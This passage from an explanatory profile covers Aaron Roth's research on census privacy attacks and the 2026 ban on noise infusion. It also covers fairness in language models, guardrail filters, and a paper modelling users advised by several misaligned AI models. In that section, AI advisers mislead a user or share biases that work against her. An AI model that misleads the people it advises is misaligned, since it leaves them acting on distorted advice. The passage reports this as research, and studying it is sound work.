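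In June 2021, a three-judge court refused to block the data but did not decide whether the method was lawful. Alabama later dropped the case, and states drew their districts with the noisy figures.

### An attack with a ranking

The 52 million identifications had a weakness as evidence, because only the Bureau could check them against its confidential file to see which were correct. In a February 2023 paper, *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics*, Dick, Dwork, Kearns, Roth and three colleagues set out to show that an attacker could tell which records to trust.

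Their program starts with a random list of invented people and adjusts it until its statistics match the published ones as closely as possible. Many different lists could match, so the program repeats the process from new random starts. It then ranks each distinct record by how often it turns up, because a record that keeps reappearing is probably one that any matching list would have to include.

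The true 2010 records are secret, so the researchers used about 312 million synthetic records released by the Bureau and calculated the statistics in its tables from those. They attacked one random census tract (roughly 4,000 people) in each state and 300 of the much smaller blocks. To check that the program wasn't just guessing plausible people, they compared it with guesses based on the national, state and county populations. For the hardest comparison, they split the target area's own records in half and used one half to guess the other, which gives the guesser more information than any real attacker is likely to have.

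Starting from random lists, the attack beat every comparison except this last one. When it didn't have to recover the block within the tract, more than 90% of the guesses in roughly the top half of its ranking were correct. When the researchers started the attack from the same half of the data as the guesser, it beat the last comparison too. On data from the American Community Survey, which asks about many more subjects, it beat even the hardest comparison from a random start. The researchers ran all of this on an ordinary desktop computer.

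The study has limits, several of which the researchers state. The attack is far from recovering every record, and an attacker can't tell from the ranking how likely a given record is to be right. The synthetic data also had oddities, such as too many records that appear exactly five times. A reconstructed record doesn't include a name, so identifying someone takes a further step that the researchers did not carry out.

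Penn's announcement, *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* (Fischler, 2023), was less guarded. It quotes Roth and Kearns jointly as saying that for absolute guarantees, "Differential privacy is the only game in town."

### The critics

Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), in *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction*, reran the experiments with the original code and found that the top-ranked records were the most common ones. A record that fits 100 people in a block doesn't single out any of them. The people at risk are those with rare records, and the attack was very bad at finding these. When a record appeared only once in the reconstructions, the chance that it was real and unique was at most 0.2%. The attack also invented 4 to 48 times as many kinds of record as really existed.

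Roth and his co-authors replied that a record shared by more than one person can still reveal private information. They imagined two 46-year-old married men with the same race and education. If both also have the same income and citizenship status, an attacker who reconstructs their record learns these facts about both without needing to know which man is which. This is correct in principle. Sánchez and colleagues answer that the attack works only if the reconstruction doesn't also contain false records with the same public details but different private ones, and that this reconstruction contains a great many. Roth and his co-authors gave an example but no count of how often it happens, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point.

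Their reassurance that people are hidden among others with identical records is weaker. They report that 98% of the records in the tested blocks had at least one duplicate, but the sample deliberately included each state's largest block, where duplicates are more likely. Keller and Abowd, two Census Bureau scientists who endorsed the study, say in their 2023 commentary *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality* that over 44% of Americans have a unique combination of sex and age within their block.

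Sánchez and his colleagues also object that the Bureau calculated the 2010 tables after swapping, so an attacker could recover only altered records. They add that reconstruction hardly needs a clever program. In one Alabama tract, the tables show nine white boys under one year old, seven of them not Hispanic, so the other two are Hispanic. But if anyone can recover the swapped file by subtraction, people's privacy depends on how well swapping protected them. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork 2026) cites later research on the 2010 data, which found that an attacker could infer, with 95% accuracy, the real race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common type in their block. These are the unusual people whom the critics thought safe, but the result comes from a different attack, so it doesn't support the ranking.

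Other critics cared more about the accuracy of the statistics than about the attacks. In August 2022 a group of demographers and other researchers asked the Bureau to drop differential privacy because it damaged data for small areas. Sánchez and colleagues list results such as blocks with more households than people and blocks where only children live. Four months after the request, the Bureau said it wouldn't use differential privacy for the American Community Survey in the foreseeable future.

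Roth told Fischler that policymakers may eventually side with the critics and decide that "the risks posed by non-noisy statistics are worth the transparency". This fits his view that science can't choose the trade-off. It also limits his "only game in town" remark to a claim about privacy guarantees, which a government can decide it doesn't need.

### The 2026 ban

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order that settles part of the question. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26) says that "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product". Noise infusion covers any method that protects people by randomly altering data. The Bureau must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, such as by rounding or grouping ages. It may withhold figures only as a last resort.

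The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* says the ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 method either. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau may still round numbers up or down at random in some products, with case-by-case approval, but not in the 2030 census.

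The order's stated aims are accuracy and objectivity. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a department spokesperson said "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. The complaint has some basis in the 2020 block data, but it is a weaker argument for banning every kind of noise in every product.

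Five professional bodies objected within two weeks. PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who introduced the 2020 system, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. Dwork's post, also signed by Abowd and five others, calls the order political. It quotes a think tank founded by the White House budget director, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship from the census.

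The post also shows how coarsened figures can fail to protect anyone. Two towns each have one brewery and one bottling company, and a statistician publishes only totals for pairs of businesses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two breweries employ 32 people together, both businesses in the southern town employ 28, and the two publicly owned businesses (the northern brewery and the southern bottler) employ 20. Then 32 + 20 − 28 = 24 is twice the northern brewery's staff, so that brewery employs 12 people. The statistician could prevent this by withholding the total for publicly owned businesses, but users would lose that figure, and somebody has to check for such combinations across millions of tables. In 2023 Kearns had listed coarsening among the common practices that "do not work".

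Roth did not sign the post, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on the order. The order differs from the choice he described in 2023, in which officials accept more risk to get exact figures. Hart reports that the Bureau has not changed its interpretation of the confidentiality law and still treats reconstructing and identifying individual answers as unacceptable. If the Bureau can neither add noise nor accept more risk, it has to publish less, and most of the lost data will be about small areas and small groups.

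The order's first effects are on when data are released. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from an association of people who use public data, says the order has indefinitely delayed American Community Survey data. Bureau leaders told statisticians in August that they were not discontinuing any product. They expect the survey to comply fully by 2029, and some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because agreements with the states require it. Data already published will not change. Brookings' *What’s the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned the evidence for the order and how the department adopted it. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027, which should give the first real measure of how much detail coarsening removes.

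## How have large language models changed what he says?

Roth's work on fairness and privacy depends on defining exactly what counts as a mistake, which is much harder for large language models. In an April 2024 interview with Penn Engineering, Roth said that computer scientists often no longer have well-specified definitions of performance for models that generate text and images. He thought the problems in *The Ethical Algorithm* had become more important since 2019, but "we know less about how to solve them", partly because nobody knows much about how the technology works.

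### A loan and a story

A lender can define a false rejection rate and put a fairness constraint on it because a loan application has two possible answers. A request for a story about a doctor has countless acceptable answers, so there is no single correct story to compare the model's version with and no error rate to constrain.

Kearns pointed out in the same interview that a language model does solve one precise problem, predicting the next word from the words so far, and that developers can measure precisely how well it does this. If the next word in a document was "wizard", a model that gave it a probability of 30% did better than one that gave it 10%. But hardly anyone uses ChatGPT for its next-word probabilities, and a better score doesn't mean that the stories it writes are good or fair.

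In *Responsible AI in the generative era* (2023), Kearns had already tried to apply the lending definition to generated text. He imagined a prompt about a Dr. Hanson studying a patient's chart, and a rule that the model should continue with "he" and "she" about equally often. Anyone can test that rule by generating 1,000 continuations and counting the pronouns. But the rule would presumably also have to cover other jobs, such as nurses, firefighters and pilots, and it gives silly results if the prompt mentions Dr. Hanson's beard or a player in the women's basketball league. A model might also write about women in a slightly more negative tone, which is hard to detect. Measurement is therefore part of the difficulty, but deciding which continuations are errors is the larger part.

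Finding a privacy violation used to take some cleverness, as when Sweeney matched hospital records to a voter roll. "Now you can just talk to the model", Roth said, and it may reveal something about a person in its training data. He mentioned copyright as a similar worry, since an image generator might produce a picture of Iron Man.

Kearns's 2023 essay adds a case that a search for exact copies would miss. A programmer asks for help with some code, and the model reproduces code from its training data with the variable names changed to match the programmer's. Kearns thought differential privacy might eventually help, but the usual guarantee covers one record at a time, so it is much weaker for someone whose address appears in ten documents.

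### Judging each use separately

Kearns responds to the missing definitions by judging a language model's safety or fairness for a particular use rather than in general. He told Penn Engineering that he would tolerate no toxic language in a tool that helps write bedtime stories, but probably much more in one for literary fiction. Once the use is fixed, developers again have an error rate to measure, such as the share of bedtime stories that contain a toxic passage. In a less obvious example from his 2023 essay, a marketer uses a model as a virtual focus group, asking which of two products an imagined customer would prefer. The marketer would want to keep correlations between gender and taste that a developer might want to remove from a model used for something else.

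In *Responsible AI in the wild* (Amazon Science, December 2023), Roth and Kearns described their experience at Amazon's cloud business, where both had been Amazon Scholars since 2020. Much of the research on fairness assumes that the data record each person's race or sex, but a speech transcription service receives only sound. The company therefore compared word error rates across accents. It had to collect recordings from representative speakers, rather than actors with unusually good diction, and transcribe every word. For some recordings, the speakers also reported their race and gender, so the company could compare error rates across those groups too. Roth and Kearns advise against guessing race from a voice.

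In this example, the way the service is used suggests how to define fairness. The same essay shows why this approach is hard for developers of general models. A hospital might buy the transcription service for its doctors' notes and use it on a floor where new imaging equipment hums at an unusual frequency. Error rates might rise there, and might rise more for some accents than for others, but Amazon would have had no reason to test for it. The problem is worse with language models, because one person can ask the same chatbot for both a bedtime story and a horror scene. Judging fairness by use probably works best for a finished product with a single purpose, and it leaves much of the testing to customers, who may know less about testing than the developer.

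The essay is friendlier to companies than the Brookings paper, which recommended giving regulators access to models. It proposes "bias bounties", in which a developer invites outsiders to find groups for which its model performs poorly. Roth and Kearns admit that testers had published criticism of Amazon's own services without being invited. A bounty may well reveal problems the company missed, but the company decides whether to hold one. Roth and Kearns were also writing on their employer's site.

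### Filtering the output or training the model

A guardrail model is a second model that monitors a language model's inputs and outputs and intervenes when it detects something unwanted. In 2023 Kearns called this "a natural approach" to toxicity. A year later he told Penn Engineering that it was "a step backward scientifically", which he attributed to the technology's greater power. The two remarks are compatible, since a filter can be sensible to use now and still be a worse solution than a model that has the desired property itself.

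Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in 1,000 is toxic, and that a guardrail catches 95% of toxic replies but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would stop 95 of the 100 toxic ones and block 999 harmless ones, more than ten for every toxic reply it stops. A stricter setting would catch more toxic replies but also block more harmless ones. Because a guardrail makes yes-or-no decisions, Roth and Kearns's usual methods apply to it. For example, one could check whether it blocks harmless replies more often when they are in a particular dialect.

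Roth wanted models that avoid toxic content "from the beginning". He said there was no firm scientific understanding of how to train a model to do one thing well, such as predict the next word, without it also doing another, such as produce toxic text. This is hard because a model that predicts human writing well will also predict the toxic parts well. Developers could remove those parts from the training data, but Kearns had noted in 2023 that they would need to identify them in advance and be certain that no context called for them.

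Developers now commonly train models against unwanted outputs and use filters as well. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* describes both for the company's own models. The training includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. There has also been progress with training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted considerable later training meant to restore the knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tasks, though they could still use such information if a prompt supplied it. That is roughly what Roth had asked for, but for a fairly well-defined subject. Toxicity is harder to filter out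 because it depends much more on context.

### A course on alignment

Roth's graduate course at Penn in autumn 2026, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, begins with the question of whose preferences a model trained with RLHF should learn. It treats RLHF as a way of combining many people's preferences into one.

If one user prefers reply A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The usual form of RLHF gives each reply a single score, so its scores cannot match all three majorities. The syllabus then covers Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. This resembles the COMPAS dispute, in which two reasonable definitions of fairness were incompatible.

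Other parts of the course are about how a person can rely on a model. One covers calibration, which requires, for instance, that events the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Another covers debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, and the "off-switch game", a simple model of when a machine has reason to let a person turn it off. The last part covers competition between AI providers and draws on Roth's own research.

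### Two biased advisers

In most of his earlier work, Roth asked how to build a single model that meets a definition. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025), he and his co-authors ask whether a user can do well when every available model has the wrong goals. A model may have the wrong goals because its training failed or because a company wants something its users don't.

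The user, Alice, has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know. Several AI advisers know more than she does. Each provider commits in advance to how its adviser will answer, much as a company releases a model with fixed weights. Alice knows how the advisers behave, talks to them, and then acts. The providers also care which action she takes, but they may prefer different actions than she would.

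The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to Alice's. If *u* is the value Alice places on an outcome and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the values the *k* providers place on it, there must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. (This ε measures misalignment and has nothing to do with the privacy parameter.) The paper's example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model prefers better treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out in the average.

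Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider would gain by changing its own model alone, Alice does at most 2ε worse than she would with one perfectly aligned adviser. On a scale from 0 to 1, she would do at most 0.1 worse if ε were 0.05. This result assumes that an aligned adviser could tell her which action is best. The assumption isn't needed if Alice instead tries out all the providers and then uses only the best one.

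The paper includes a case in which two lawyers both know whether the defendant is guilty, while the judge knows only that the probability of guilt is two-thirds. The table gives the value each of the three places on each outcome.

| Outcome | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, convicted | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Guilty, acquitted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent, acquitted | 2 | 0 | 2 |
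| Innocent, convicted | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, so neither is trustworthy alone. But the assumption holds exactly, because their values add up to the judge's in every row.

Suppose first that each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The judge would convict if she heard nothing, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever that is true, and also half the time when the defendant is guilty. A claim of innocence is then right half the time, which is just enough to persuade a judge who acquits when the odds are even. She would get 2 on average if she always reached the right verdict. Instead she gets 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everybody, so the advice doesn't help her.

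This arrangement doesn't last once the lawyers take each other into account. The prosecutor gets only 2/3 on average, because half of the guilty defendants go free, but would get 4/3 by telling the judge the truth. The defence lawyer would then fall from 1 to 2/3 and couldn't prevent this, because the judge would already know the truth.

The same reasoning rules out every other bad equilibrium. If the judge knows the truth, the lawyers get 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to the 2 she gets. If she gets less than 2, the lawyers' total is also less than 2, so at least one of them gets less than they would if she knew the truth and has a reason to reveal it. The general proof uses the same argument with weights, more advisers and an allowance for ε.

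### When the biases don't cancel

The argument fails if the advisers share a bias. Suppose the judge can also postpone the trial. This is worth 1.7 to her and 3 to each lawyer, because the lawyers charge by the day. If neither lawyer says anything useful, she will postpone, since convicting would give her only about 1.67. Neither lawyer has a reason to say anything useful, because no verdict is worth more than 2 to either of them. The judge therefore gets 1.7, when she would have got 2 if she had known the truth. No weighted average of the lawyers' values can remove a preference that both of them have.

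The doctor's models could have the same problem. Their sponsors disagree about which drug to prescribe, but they may all prefer some drug to none. AI companies might likewise all prefer answers that keep people using chatbots, and adding another company with the same preference wouldn't help.

Collina and colleagues also give a reason for the assumption that doesn't depend on rival interests. If developers all aim at the user's values and miss in different directions, their errors should average out. The paper gives a number of models that is enough for this:

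*k* > (ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ) / 2ε²

where δ is the chance of failure. With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,660 models with independent errors. Fewer may be enough, because the formula gives every model equal weight and better weights may exist. But there are nothing like that many providers, and models that learn from much the same text probably make some of the same errors.

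The experiments are more encouraging, up to a point. In one, the researchers had one language model reword a prompt in 100 ways and another rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under each version. They then looked for the weighted average of these ratings that came closest to a target set. Its mean squared error was about 52% lower than that of the best single version. With film ratings the reduction was about 71%. The target in the ethics test came from a language model following the original prompt, so a mixture of rewordings might be expected to come close to it. But the results were similar when the researchers started from quite different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. The film test used real people's average ratings as its target. Another test compared nine language models with individual Americans on opinion polls, and a mixture of models again came closer than any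 single one.

These tests measure average error, while ε in the main definition is the largest error over all actions and states. The paper shows that the proof for choosing a single provider works under a weaker condition, but a low average error still doesn't guarantee a small ε where it matters. The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers, and the user did at least as well as the theory predicted, usually better. No commercial providers took part, so the results don't show whether real companies would behave this way.

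Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is idealised. It assumes that Alice draws correct conclusions from everything she hears, that the providers reach an equilibrium that is hard even to compute, and that all users want the same thing. Roth questions the last assumption in the first part of his course. The paper leaves open how to audit whether a market meets the condition, and what regulation would encourage companies to meet it.

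The model also leaves out most of what people worry about when they discuss catastrophic risk from AI. The advisers can mislead Alice, but only she acts, and the worst outcome is a zero on a fixed scale. The model doesn't cover a system that acts on its own against people's wishes. The off-switch game in Roth's course is closer to that concern, but teaching it doesn't commit him to a view of how likely a catastrophe is. He gives no estimate in the syllabus, the paper, the 2024 interview or his Amazon essays.

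### AI as a research colleague

Roth has been much more specific about AI in his own work. In March 2026, he and Kearns wrote in Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* that they had used AI agents to write a 50-page paper over three weeks in the summer of 2025, work that would normally have taken months. They already had the outlines of the proofs, and the AI filled in the details. It also proved a small result they hadn't known about, which simplified one of their main arguments. They say AI contributed ideas crucial to the results in later papers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* acknowledges help from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with code and with proving lemmas.

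They compare the tools to a "smart, broadly educated but occasionally error-prone colleague" and estimate that perhaps three-quarters of the proofs they produce are correct. If a paper needed five such proofs, and the errors were independent, all five would be right about 24% of the time. An expert can find the faulty step and ask again, but someone who can't find it will build on a mistake. The three-quarters estimate is based on the tools they had used by early 2026, which they expected to change quickly.

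Doctoral students learn to recognise a promising proof by struggling through the details, and Kearns and Roth's main worry about students is that AI now does that work for them. They suggest that junior researchers should write some papers "the old-fashioned way", perhaps with separate training in the new tools, and compare this to teaching arithmetic without calculators. A student whose rivals publish faster with AI has a strong reason not to comply, so whole departments would probably need to back the suggestion.

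Kearns and Roth also worry about peer review, which in their view exists mainly to direct researchers' limited attention to the work that deserves it. AI makes it easy to produce a paper that looks finished, but reviewers need a lot of time to discover that it is wrong or uninteresting. As a short-term fix, they propose automated correctness checks, including formal verification, in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Reviewers could then focus on whether a result is useful or interesting, which Kearns and Roth thought the models still couldn't judge.
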